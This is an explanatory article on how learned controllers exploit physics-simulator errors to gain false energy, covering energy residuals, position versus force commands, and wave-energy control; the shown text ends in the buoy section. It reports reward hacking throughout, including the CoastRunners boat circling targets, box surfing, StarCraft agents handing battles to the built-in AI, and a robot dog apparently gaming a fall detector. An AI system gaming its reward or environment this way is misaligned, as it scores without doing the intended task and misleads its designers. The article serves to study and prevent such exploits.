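# Energy-creating exploits by learned controllers in simulated physical systems

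## What it means for a controller to create energy

A controller is the part of a machine that sets the motor commands, many times a second. Engineers often train controllers by trial and error in a physics simulation, then move them to the real machine. The simulation is never an exact copy, and it can wrongly supply energy that the real machine would never have. For example, a simulated joint may push harder than any motor could, a contact may fling an object across the room, or water may give too much thrust for the work put in. An *energy-creating exploit* is behaviour by which a controller raises its score using energy that is available in the simulation but not in the real system.

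### Learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. At each step it receives the *state*, a set of numbers describing the system, and issues an *action*. The simulator computes the next state, and a formula turns the result into a *reward*. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the controller's observations to its commands, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over a run. Control engineers call the controlled system the *plant*, whether it is real or simulated.

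Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, trained a controller to balance a pendulum on a cart. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. The action is a motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts, chosen a hundred times a second. The reward is 1 for every step in which the cart stays within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright, and 0 otherwise. Friction, motors and energy are represented only in the simulator's equations, not in the reward, so the policy's behaviour can only be as physically realistic as those equations.

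People train controllers in simulation rather than on the real cart because learning can take tens of thousands of attempts. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, add that real experiments are slow, need experts to run them and wear out expensive equipment. But *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) states that there are no perfect simulators, and treats the "reality gap" as a large number of separate gaps, one for each physical effect that a simulator gets wrong. Some of these errors are deliberate approximations. Others are bugs, such as the mistyped constants, terms dropped from hand-derived equations, and numerical methods swapped for speed that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) list in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*.

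Such errors don't cancel out, even when the simulator overrates some motions and underrates others, because training keeps whatever scores well. Suppose ten ways of walking are each truly worth 100 points, and the simulator independently misjudges each by +10 or −10 with even odds. The average error is zero, but the chance that at least one gets +10 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the winner almost certainly scores 110 in simulation and 100 on the machine. Real training improves a controller gradually instead of choosing from a list, but it also favours motions that the simulator overrates.

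Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimization bias and write it as

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, ξ for physical parameters such as masses and friction, J for the expected score, and Ĵₙ for the average score over n simulators with different draws of ξ. The bias cannot be negative, even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased. Its expected size does not grow, and generally falls, as n rises. This is one argument for *domain randomisation*, which means training across many simulated plants with varied parameters so that the policy does not depend on one of them. However, the formula treats the real plant as one more draw from the same distribution, so increasing n does not correct for a force that every sampled simulator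 lacks.

The same trouble appears when engineers learn the simulator itself from data. Fitting a model usually means minimising its average error, whereas a policy's fate depends on the error along the particular path it ends up taking. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the illustration of a model that is 99% accurate on average and wrong on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit over and over. They propose judging a simulator by its worst case, the largest gap over all policies between the simulated score and the real one. There is some evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide. In Singh's *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), all 18 fine-tuned copies of a simulator for a four-legged robot predicted motion better than the original one step and eight steps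 ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. (Those tests ran in a second, hand-built simulation and not on a robot, and a policy can fail without exploiting anything.)

### The energy balance

Energy is a useful thing to check because the accounts have to close. Over any stretch of time,

$$\Delta E = W_{\text{act}} + W_{\text{env}} - D$$

ΔE is the change in the system's mechanical energy, kinetic plus potential. W_act is the work the actuators do on the system, W_env is the work done on it by outside forces (a shove, a gust of wind, a moving floor), and D is the energy removed by friction and damping, counted as a positive number. Work is force times distance along the force, or torque times angle, so an engineer can compute every term from quantities most simulators already log. Potential energy already accounts for gravity, so W_env excludes it.

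Whatever is left over is the *unexplained energy*:

$$R = \Delta E - W_{\text{act}} - W_{\text{env}} + D$$

Suppose a simulated arm gains 12 joules while its motor does 7 joules of work, damping removes 2, and outside forces do no work on it. The motor and damping account for a gain of only 5 joules, so the simulation created the remaining R = 12 − 7 − 0 + 2 = 7 joules. (R equals the motor's work here only by coincidence.) A positive R means the simulation created energy, and a negative R means it lost energy that damping doesn't account for.

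Researchers already use versions of this quantity. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines an energy error as the absolute difference between the change in total energy and the work done by the actuators, averaged over 10,000 imagined trajectories of 16 steps each. That definition has no term for damping or outside work, and the absolute value removes the sign, which is needed to tell created energy from lost energy. The residual in Gu and Yan's *Beyond Geometric Closure* (2026) is the energy change minus the work done by motor, external and friction forces. It agrees with R because the work done by friction is −D.

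*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that one can view modelling errors as extra forces on the system. An extra force on a moving body does work, and R is the total of that work. Gu and Yan derive this exactly for linkages with a single driven crank, where the energy residual is the torque error multiplied by the crank's speed and summed over time. An extra force on a body at rest therefore adds nothing to R, however large the force.

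Predicted motion can also be geometrically correct while its energy is badly wrong. Gu and Yan tested two versions of KeyCLD, a neural network that learns the dynamics of such linkages, each trained in a different way on exact positions. All 324 of its forecasts passed every geometric check in both versions, with rods keeping their lengths and joints staying connected, but none met the energy tolerance of 0.05 joules. The average energy error was 22.5 joules in one version and 2.9 joules in the other.

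R is never exactly zero in a simulation, because computers advance time in finite steps. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael note that the power balance for a damped, motor-driven system has a minimum level of numerical drift even when the simulation is working correctly. A small R is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the R that a normal run of the same simulator produces.

### Three sources of false energy

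False energy can enter through the solver, the actuator, or something the model leaves out. R directly reveals energy that enters through the solver. In the other two cases, the simulator's energy balance may close even though it is wrong about the machine. The evidence varies in quality, so it helps to distinguish observed exploits, simulator faults that a policy could exploit, and worked examples with invented numbers.

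When a solver breaks its own energy balance, a ball dropped from one metre can bounce back to 1.2 metres. The error can arise in the method that steps the motion forward or in the *contact solver*, the part of a physics engine that computes the forces between touching bodies. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a simulated robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. The benchmark's can has a mass of 10 grams, so it went from almost no kinetic energy to about 2.4 joules. This was a simulator fault and not an exploit, since the policy had placed the can correctly and the benchmark recorded a failure when it flew out. A policy would benefit from learning to trigger the fault only if the task rewarded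 making the can fly.

An exploit that relies on an ideal actuator is harder to detect. A cyclist who climbs a one-in-ten hill at 40 kilometres an hour without tiring does not violate conservation of energy, because the legs supply the work. But a rider and bicycle of 80 kilograms would need nearly 870 watts before air resistance, which few people can sustain beyond a short sprint. Similarly, suppose the arm's energy rises by 12 joules, damping removes 2, and the simulated motor does 14 joules of work, so R = 0. If the real motor gives at most 50 watts and the movement lasts a tenth of a second, it can supply only 5 joules. The other 9 joules do not appear in R. Detecting them requires comparing W_act with the actuator's *saturation*, the limit beyond which it delivers no more force, speed or power. In a milder version, the hardware could supply the work but the reward does not penalize energy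 use, so the policy has no incentive to limit it.

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish using a motor model that was nearly rigid, nearly massless and instantaneous. They measured the actual motor only after deployment and found it weak, heavy, limited in speed and delayed by about 14 milliseconds. Its fitted position gain, which sets how hard the motor pulls toward its commanded angle, was 5.41, compared with 800 in the model. The fish still swam in the pool. They attribute this to a hard limit on how fast the controller could beat the tail, so a controller trained with an ideal actuator may not learn an exploit even though the actuator makes one possible.

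The remaining source is a loss or a reaction force that the model omits. If a fan on a sailing boat blows at the sail, a model that includes the push on the sail but omits the equal push backwards on the fan will move the boat across the lake. Box surfing, in which simulated hide-and-seek players rode on boxes by pushing themselves along without touching the ground, is similar. In such cases, R depends on whether D is the friction loss in the model or in the real system. If the arm gains 12 joules from 12 joules of motor work in a model with no damping, R is zero. If the real joint would lose 4 joules over the same movement, using D = 4 gives R = 4. Gu and Yan do something similar when they take masses, inertias and friction from an independent reference instead of the model under test.

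The fish is the best observed case, though an incomplete one. The fluid model computes force from the body's current velocity and ignores the wake's history, and thrust grows with the square of tail speed. Tail speed is proportional to stroke size times frequency, so a 4-centimetre stroke once a second and a 1-centimetre stroke four times a second produce the same thrust. When Maloney and colleagues let a policy command the tail directly, it settled on a small, fast flutter. Only 44% of its tail-velocity power lay below 4 hertz, the top of the band in which they had fitted the fluid model. They attribute this to "free reward" from whatever the model cannot penalise. But they never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish or computed an energy balance. The flutter exploits an omission in the model, but nobody has measured how much of its thrust was false.

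Omitting an energy loss from a simulation can also make a controller fail on real hardware without any exploit. Xu and Tran trained a second cart-pole policy on a simplified model with no friction in the cart or the hinge. It balanced the pendulum in simulation, but on the real apparatus it failed in three of five runs and jittered back and forth in the other two. The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps. Their sensitivity analysis points to the missing cart friction as a main cause, but the simplified model also omitted some rotational inertia and linearized the nonlinear terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate friction. Any difference between the simulated plant and the real one is called *model mismatch*. To classify this case as an energy-creating exploit, one would have to show that the policy gained reward from the missing friction.

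### A faulty reward or a faulty environment

Energy-creating exploits are a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and divides the reward hacking among them into two kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and on average outscored human players by 20% without finishing the race. The simulated boat worked as intended, but the agent could earn more points by hitting targets than by finishing. In the second kind, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that the agent can exploit.

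Most false energy comes from errors in the simulated physics rather than in the reward. For example, "swim to the target" is a sound objective for a simulated fish, and refining it will not restore a wake that the simulator omits. The remedy is to correct the physics or keep the policy out of the region where the physics is wrong.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy. In one of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the zone in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and won for them. The researchers changed the rules at the zone's edge. If they had instead deducted points for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Actuator work with no energy limit or penalty is also ambiguous, since one engineer will add an energy penalty to the reward and another will put a finite battery in the model.

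The pattern can appear without reinforcement learning, or even without a controller. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposed shapes for solar collectors and a simulator scored them. The first runs produced designs that scored extremely high, including some with tiers that floated in the air and others that exploited the coarse steps in the optics simulation. The researchers patched the scoring function or the simulator and searched again.

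Some surprising gains in energy are real. A child can make a swing go higher without being pushed by standing up at the bottom of the arc and squatting at the ends. Suppose a 40-kilogram child swings out to 30 degrees and rises 20 centimetres with each stand. Standing up at the bottom, against gravity and the outward pull of the swing, takes about 99 joules, and squatting at the end returns about 68. The child's legs supply the difference of about 31 joules per half swing, so R is zero. A simulated robot that learned to pump a swing this way would have learned a technique that works in reality, provided its hardware could supply the power. Standing up in 0.4 seconds takes about 250 watts. A robot with a 100-watt motor could not do it, so if its simulator set no limit on power, the same motion would be an energy-creating exploit.

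Energy from outside the system can also be real. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an electronic oscillator on physical hardware. The search instead produced a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. This was reward hacking, because the goal was an oscillator, but the signals carried real energy from the surroundings, so that energy belongs under W_env.

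## Choosing between position demand and force demand

A policy outputs numbers, and an engineer decides what they command. An output of 0.3 could set a simulated elbow's target angle to 0.3 radians or apply 0.3 newton-metres of torque to it. A *position demand* specifies where a joint or actuator should be, and a lower-level controller or the simulator determines the force. A *force demand* specifies the force or torque to apply, and the physics determines the motion. The choice matters for false energy because a position demand can make it hard to see how much force, and so how much work, a motion takes.

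### From command to motion

A physics simulator normally computes motion from forces. At each time step, typically a few milliseconds long, it adds up the forces on a body, divides by the body's mass to get an acceleration, and uses that to update the velocity and then the position. A direct force command is one of the forces in that sum. If the policy commands 40 newton-metres at a knee, the simulator applies 40 newton-metres between thigh and shin, and the leg moves as far as its weight and contacts allow, or not at all if the load is heavy enough.

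With a prescribed position, or *kinematic* target, the simulator takes the new position as given and works out the velocity that gets the body there. According to NVIDIA's *PxRigidDynamic* documentation, the company's PhysX physics engine sets the velocity so that the body reaches the requested pose within one time step. Comments in the PhysX source code, reproduced by Code Browser, describe such a body as having infinite mass and being unaffected by forces, with motion that "is always fully carried out". A command to move a gripper 5 centimetres in a 10-millisecond step therefore moves it at 5 metres per second, however heavy the crate it is holding.

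A PD position target sits between these two. A *PD controller* turns the target into a torque, and the simulator then applies that torque like any other:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here q is the joint's angle, q* the target and q̇ the joint's speed. The position gain k_p acts like the stiffness of a spring stretched from the joint to the target, and k_d acts like a damper. The joint can now lag, overshoot or stall, but the torque grows in proportion to the error, and the formula sets no upper limit on it.

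A bounded PD target adds one operation, clipping τ to ±τ_max before the simulator applies it. Once τ reaches that limit, moving the target further away does not change the torque.

Whether an actuator's force is bounded often depends on an easily overlooked setting. The physics engine MuJoCo has separate switches for limiting an actuator's command and its force, as Debian's *MjActuator.cs* shows, and it clamps the force only if the second switch is on. NVIDIA's MuJoCo importer for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, sets the default force range to plus or minus the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An example in the documentation of ros2_control, a framework for robot software, defines a position actuator with a gain of 25,000 and a command range of 0 to 2, with no force range in the same line. If the target jumped from one end of that range to the other, the spring term would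 be 50,000 newtons, or newton-metres for a rotating joint. These examples are settings that a policy could exploit, not reported exploits.

### What a prescribed position costs

The force behind a prescribed motion is easy to recover, since it is just mass times acceleration. Suppose a policy moves a mass m back and forth as x = A sin(ωt), with no friction and no other load. Then

$$F = -mA\omega^2 \sin(\omega t), \qquad P = F\dot{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,mA^2\omega^3 \sin(2\omega t)$$

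so the peak force is mAω² and the peak power is mA²ω³/2. For 10 kilograms moving 0.1 metres to each side five times a second, ω is 31.4 radians per second, the peak force is about 987 newtons and the peak power about 1,550 watts. An actuator limited to 200 newtons could follow a sine wave of only about 2 centimetres. (Switching the full 200 newtons back and forth would stretch that to 2.5.)

The net work over a full cycle is zero, because the actuator absorbs as much energy while braking as it supplies while accelerating. A simulator that recorded only net work would show the actuator using no energy. A real motor that cannot store its braking energy would have to supply 49 joules per stroke, or about 490 watts on average.

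Doubling the frequency at the same amplitude quadruples the force and multiplies the power by eight. If position is prescribed, none of this counts against the policy, so fast, small movements appear more efficient than they are. The robotic fish's flutter, with strokes a quarter as long and four times as frequent, gives the same thrust in the fluid model, but moving the tail's own mass takes four times the peak force and power. The idealised motor model leaves out most of that increase.

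A pendulum shows how prescribed motion can build up energy over time. Suppose a policy controls the length of a 1-metre string holding a 1-kilogram bob. It shortens the string to 0.95 metres each time the bob passes the bottom and lets it out again at each end of the swing, where the bob is momentarily at rest. A child pumps a swing in the same way by standing up at the bottom and crouching at each end.

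Pulling along the string has no turning effect about the pivot, so the product of speed and length stays constant, and the bob speeds up by a factor of 1/0.95. Its kinetic energy rises by the square of that. The shorter string adds a third factor, because the bob has to swing through a larger angle to reach a given height. If θ is the largest angle before the pull and θ′ the largest angle after it,

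$$1 - \cos\theta' = \left(\frac{1}{0.95}\right)^{3} (1 - \cos\theta) \approx 1.17\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

A 60-degree swing grows to 65.4 degrees after one half-swing. At the bottom, the winch does 1.02 joules of work, 0.49 to lift the bob and 0.53 to speed it up. It gets back 0.20 joules when it lowers the bob at the end of the swing, so its net work is about 0.82 joules per half-swing. The growth compounds, so a pendulum that starts at 5 degrees passes 60 degrees after 32 half-swings, or roughly half a minute.

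All of that energy has a source in the model, so the unexplained energy R is zero. The average power is also modest, at less than 1 watt. The problem shows up in the force. At the bottom of a 60-degree swing the string carries 19.6 newtons, half of it the bob's weight and half the pull that keeps the bob moving in a circle. A winch limited to 15 newtons could not hold the string at 1 metre, let alone shorten it, and the bob would pull string off the drum. It could hold the length only for swings of up to about 43 degrees. A position drive keeps working beyond that angle with no sign of a problem, and an energy budget alone would not reveal one either.

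### Jumps in a PD target

A PD controller with a fixed target is fairly harmless. It behaves like a spring and a damper, so it can return only the energy that someone stored in the spring. But the policy moves the target many times a second, and every jump stretches the spring with no work by anything in the simulated world. If the joint is sitting at its target and the target jumps by an angle D, the spring gains

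$$\Delta E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k_p D^2$$

With a gain of 400 newton-metres per radian, a 0.5-radian jump in the target position adds 50 joules to the controller's virtual spring and produces an initial torque of 200 newton-metres. The real machine has no such spring, so its motor would have to supply the energy as the joint moves. A second 0.5-radian jump in the same direction, before the joint has responded, adds another 150 joules, because the energy grows with the square of the total error.

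With a torque limit of 40 newton-metres, the motor can do at most 40 × 0.5 = 20 joules of work over 0.5 radians of travel. Without damping it does 18, because the torque drops below the limit over the last 0.1 radians. The limit does not cap power. At 10 radians per second, 40 newton-metres is 400 watts, and a real motor gives less torque the faster it turns. Some simulation tools model this drop in torque. The robot-learning library mjlab, for instance, has an actuator that clamps the PD torque according to the joint's speed. A torque limit also does not cap the total energy over a long run, which requires something like an energy tank.

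Lowering the gain is no substitute for a limit. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give a formula that converts any torque command into a position target that produces the same torque:

$$q^{*} = q + \frac{\tau + k_d\,\dot{q}}{k_p}$$

A PD controller with a gain of 400 applies 40 newton-metres to a joint at rest when the target is 0.1 radians ahead. With a gain of 50, the target must be 0.8 radians ahead to produce the same torque. A policy with a soft controller can therefore push just as hard by setting a more distant target. Bronars and colleagues trained a policy that held a pose stiffly against random pushes even though its PD gains were low. Unless something restricts the torque or the target, a PD position demand allows the same forces as a force demand.

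When a robot is touching something, even a tiny change in its position target can produce too much force. *ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets general-purpose AI models operate a robot arm. In one simulated test, the arm must determine whether a door handle is locked or merely stiff. A stiff handle gives way at 6 to 11 newtons, and anything above 15 newtons counts as damage. A hand-written script using a stiff arm and position targets classified all 50 doors correctly, but it damaged all 25 locked handles and one of the stiff ones, because even a 1-millimetre probe pressed with about 25 newtons. As the paper puts it, "Position targets put no bound on force." The script involved no learning, so this result is evidence about position commands, not an observed exploit.

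One remedy is to limit how far the target may lead the hand. If the controller acts as a spring of stiffness K and the lead never exceeds L, a steadily pressing hand cannot exert more than about K × L. On the real arm, the stiffness was 0.75 to 1 newton per millimetre, so an 8-millimetre lead limited the steady force to at most about 8 newtons. A fast-moving hand can still hit harder because of its momentum. In the simulated tasks that involved a handle, the AI model GPT-6 Astra damaged the handle in 17 of 40 episodes when it had only position moves, and in none when it had the full set of force tools. Those tools also measure force and stop on contact, so the lead limit explains only part of the improvement.

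### A humanoid arm trained with perfect tracking

The clearest recent case of a policy learning under prescribed motion is in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein, 2026). For apple picking, a policy was trained to move the seven-joint left arm of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot of about 35 kilograms. Every 10 milliseconds the policy chose a small change in each joint's position. The training simulator assumed perfect tracking, so it converted the change into a velocity of up to 2.5 radians per second and gave the joint that velocity instantly. A joint could go from rest to full speed in one step, an acceleration of 250 radians per second squared. The simulator calculated the torque the movement would have required only afterwards.

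That torque reached 199 newton-metres at the shoulder, although the average was under 5. The reward penalised torque by 0.00005 times its square. At 199 newton-metres, the penalty is about 2 points per step, compared with a bonus of 700 for reaching the target, so it did little to discourage the peaks. The policy reached 69.9% of 1,000 random targets and used an average of 98 joules per success. A smooth, hand-designed trajectory reached all of them using 22 joules each, but it was given the final joint angles in advance.

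Deniz and colleagues then froze the policy and ran it in MuJoCo with full dynamics. A PD controller now had to produce the motion, with a limit of 25 newton-metres on most joints and 5 on two of the wrist joints. They tried four position gains on 100 targets:

| Position gain | Success with perfect tracking | Success with full dynamics | Steps clipped at a limit | Mean energy per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
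| 30 | 72% | 42% | 11.8% | 231 J |
| 50 | 72% | 44% | 35.0% | 351 J |
| 100 | 72% | 55% | 61.7% | 660 J |
| 400 | 72% | 56% | 95.5% | 1,025 J |

Success fell by 16 to 30 percentage points. The apparent advantage of high gains may be noise, since a second run at a gain of 400, with 200 targets, succeeded only 46% of the time. The rise in energy is far too large to be noise. At a gain of 400, the largest allowed change of target, about 0.17 radians, already produces a demand of 67 newton-metres, so the controller spent nearly all its time at the torque limit.

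The paper attributes part of the gap to targets that the arm cannot reach. The arm could get within 2 centimetres of only 24 of 80 points sampled from the intended apple-picking space. But unreachable targets can't explain much of the drop in the table, because both simulators used the same targets and the policy reached 72% of them under perfect tracking. Other possible explanations include slow or weak actuators and collisions, since under full dynamics the arm sometimes got stuck near the torso, which never happened in training.

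The policy earned its training score while using torques about eight times the later limit. At the lowest gain, success still fell by 30 points, although only 11.8% of steps hit a limit. That drop looks more like the effect of an arm lagging behind its commands than of the policy losing force it relied on. Distinguishing the two would take a second policy trained with the torque limit from the start, and none was trained. The case is best read as an observed reliance on force that the actuator could not supply, with an energy-creating exploit possible but unproven.

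The same policy also worked on the real robot. It ran with a gain of 50 and the torque limit, and was given only targets that the arm could reach at a safe distance from the torso. All 30 attempts ended within the training tolerance of 4 centimetres and 8.6 degrees. No joint exceeded 20.9 newton-metres, so the huge simulated torques were not essential to the task, at least for these easier targets. However, one joint turned at 8.8 radians per second, more than three times the speed cap in training. The cap applied to the commanded velocity, which under perfect tracking was also the actual velocity.

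### Why people use position targets anyway

Position targets often make learning easier. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2017), an early comparison, trained simulated two-dimensional characters (a biped, a raptor and a dog) to imitate reference motions such as walking and running. It compared four kinds of action: joint torques, target joint velocities, target joint angles for a PD controller, and activations of simulated muscles. All four had the same torque limits, and the policy issued commands 60 times a second.

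Peng and van de Panne found that PD targets learned fastest on five of the seven motions and scored at or near the top on all of them. Direct torque was among the worst. The difference was negligible for the simple biped's run, where both scored about 0.90 out of 1, but large for the raptor's, where torque scored 0.61 and PD targets 0.95. Issuing commands less often also hurt torque policies more. A PD controller keeps correcting the joint between commands, whereas a torque command stays the same until the next one arrives, even if the leg has already overshot.

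These results may favour position commands because the reward was mostly about matching positions and velocities. Peng and van de Panne reply that the hard part was balance and foot placement, which the reference poses do little to specify. They also concede that their torque limits were large compared with what might be physically possible, and they did not measure energy. Their experiment shows that PD targets are easier to learn with, but not that a real machine could perform the motions.

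Muscles are a middle case. A simulated muscle's force falls as it contracts faster, which gives the actuator a built-in power limit, and the muscle policy still scored 0.95 on the raptor's run. It learned more slowly than the PD policy and needed a separate optimisation of the muscles for each character and motion, which took about 50 hours. That optimisation could choose each muscle's maximum force, among other properties, so the process meant to raise the score also partly set the power limit.

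By 2026 position control was the standard choice for learned manipulation, and Bronars and colleagues asked which gains to use. They tested gains spanning more than two orders of magnitude on seven simulated tasks, including drawer opening and humanoid walking. For each setting they retuned how the policy's output was converted to a target, for example by rescaling it or by measuring it from the joint's current position instead of the previous target. Reinforcement learning then found a policy with at least 99% success on every task at all four extremes of stiffness and damping. So a policy may train successfully even when the gains are wrong for the hardware.

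Bronars and colleagues tested a range of gain settings on a real Franka Research 3 arm. For each setting, they fitted a simulator to the arm's response to smooth, wave-like commands, trained a reaching policy in it, and compared 30 real runs with the simulated ones. Controllers that were both stiff and heavily damped gave the best simulator fit, with over ten times less error than other settings, but they transferred worst. The arm oscillated rapidly, and varying the simulator's parameters by 10% during training did not stop the oscillation. The controller was stable under smooth commands, but oscillation began when a policy reacted to the arm's motion.

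They hypothesize that a stiff controller responds to small errors with large torques, which push the arm into states that the policy never encountered in simulation. This fits the spring formula, in which the energy of a jump is proportional to the gain. But they did not measure energy, and delay in the real control loop could produce similar oscillations. Across all gain settings, lowering the command rate from 100 to 10 a second cut the share of runs that ended in jitter from 21.8% to 5.0%, but it also makes the policy react more slowly.

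### Exploits under force demand

Force demand makes the effort explicit but does not ensure that the force could exist. The best-known example is the box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in MuJoCo. Each player was a sphere that moved by applying a force to itself along two horizontal axes and a torque about the vertical axis. It could also grab objects and lock them in place. Seekers scored a point for every moment they could see a hider, and hiders scored when all of them were out of sight. Boxes and ramps affected the reward only through their effect on hiding and seeking.

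The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. They moved the box by gripping it beneath them and applying the usual movement force to themselves. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

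The trick worked because the simulator applied the movement force whether or not the player was touching the ground. A real person walks by pushing backwards on the ground, which pushes them forwards. A person standing on a box can push only against the box, so the forces on the person and the box cancel and the pair goes nowhere. In the game, the force on the player came with no opposite force on the box, so the two moved off together.

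An energy check would probably miss this surfing, because R is zero whether the engineer counts the movement force as an actuator, with its work in W_act, or as an outside force, with its work in W_env. A momentum check would catch it immediately, since the player and box gain horizontal momentum that nothing in the scene, including the floor, has supplied. This exploit has been observed, and it depends on where the force acts, not on its size, so a tighter force limit would only have made the surfing slower. The fix is to apply the force between two bodies, as a joint motor does, or to switch it off when the player leaves the ground. OpenAI notes in its account of the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or physics engine in ways its builders did not intend.

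Direct torque control can cause other problems. On bumpy ground, the simulated dog of Peng and van de Panne did surprisingly well under torque control, with an unnatural, jittery gait. They suspect that the jitter kept the dog's trunk from resting on the ground long enough for the simulation to register a fall. If so, the policy was exploiting the fall detector. Whether it also gained false energy is unknown.

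### Which command to choose

For most robots, a PD target with bounded torque is the sensible default, because many machines accept position commands and policies learn well with them. The bound should match the real actuator's limits, including its loss of torque at speed, and the simulated gains should match those on the hardware. Limiting how far the target can move ahead of the joint's position is a useful second safeguard, especially in contact. Logging how often the torque hits its limit also helps, because a policy that spends 95% of its time there is in effect choosing only the direction of the push. If the real actuator's response is too complicated for a bounded PD formula, engineers can fit a learned actuator model instead.

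There is little reason to use a PD target without a torque limit, except that some tools offer it by default. It is acceptable when the targets move slowly and the logged torques stay far below what the motor can deliver, but then adding the limit has no downside.

Commanding force directly suits hardware that takes torque commands, and tasks that depend on controlling force or energy, such as pressing on a fragile part or drawing power from waves with a buoy. The work is easy to calculate because the command is the force. However, training is often harder, the policy has to issue commands at a higher rate, and someone has to check that every force has a limit and a body to push against.

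Prescribed positions are best kept for things that the policy does not drive, such as a conveyor belt or a moving platform whose motor can easily handle the load. They are also useful for exploring which movements are worth training in full, since the simulator can save computation by skipping the dynamics. An engineer who uses them this way should calculate the force and power each movement requires and compare them with the actuator's data sheet before trusting the score.

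## Counting energy when the reward is energy

In most tasks, false energy raises a controller's reward indirectly, by letting it move faster or lift more. When the reward measures energy itself, such as the electricity a generator produces or the power a vehicle saves, false energy adds to it directly. The main example is wave power. A good wave-energy controller uses energy to get more back, so its reward can be a small difference between two large flows, and a modest error in either flow can make a net loss look like a gain.

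### How a buoy makes electricity

The simplest wave energy converter is a buoy that bobs up and down, or *heaves*, against something fixed such as the seabed. Between the two sits the *power take-off*, the machine that turns the motion into electricity. It might be a winch that drives a generator, or a hydraulic ram. When it resists the buoy with a force F_p while the buoy moves at velocity v, it absorbs power at the rate

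$$P = F_p\,v$$

A power take-off that resists with a force of 1,000 newtons while the buoy rises at half a metre per second absorbs 500 watts. If its force acts in the direction of the buoy's motion, the absorbed power P is negative, and the take-off is using energy to push the buoy.

Pushing the buoy can increase the net energy captured by correcting the timing of its motion. A floating buoy behaves like a mass on a spring, since the water lifts it harder the deeper it sinks, and a small buoy usually bobs faster than ocean waves arrive. Its velocity then falls out of step with the wave force, so the waves do work on it in one part of the cycle and it returns much of that energy to the water in another. The take-off can correct the timing by acting as a spring, often one with negative stiffness, which pushes the buoy away from its resting point and slows its natural bobbing. A spring returns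 whatever energy it absorbs, so the take-off has to supply energy during part of each cycle and recover it later. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow *reactive power*.

In *WEC Controls*, a white paper for the US Department of Energy, Previsic, Karthikeyan and Scruggs (2020) sort power take-offs partly by whether they can return power to the sea. Those that can are more expensive and complex. The benefit of good control depends heavily on the design. Optimal control raised average annual power capture by more than 200% for a heaving buoy, but by only about 20% for a floating oscillating water column, in which waves drive air through a turbine. Forbidding negative power would therefore be a crude way to keep out false energy, because it would sometimes exclude real energy too. Previsic and colleagues also warn that controllers tend to enlarge a device's motion, which can take it outside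 the range where the model has been validated.

### A missing reaction force

A bobbing buoy makes waves of its own, and they carry energy away. The water pushes back on the buoy with a force that opposes its velocity, known as *radiation damping*. Suppose the wave force has amplitude F, the buoy's velocity has amplitude V, and the two are exactly in step. If R is the damping from the buoy's own waves, the mean power left for the take-off is

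$$\bar P = \tfrac{1}{2}FV - \tfrac{1}{2}RV^2$$

The gain grows with V and the loss with V², so the net power is greatest at V = F/(2R), where it equals F²/(8R). With F = 1,000 newtons and R = 500 newton-seconds per metre, the net power peaks at 250 watts at 1 metre per second and falls to zero at 2 metres per second.

In a model that omits R, the predicted power keeps rising with the buoy's speed. At 3 metres per second, the model predicts an output of 1,500 watts. A real buoy at that speed would take 1,500 watts from the waves but lose 2,250 watts by making new ones, so it would need 750 watts from another source to keep moving. A policy trained in that model would speed the buoy up until it hit some other limit.

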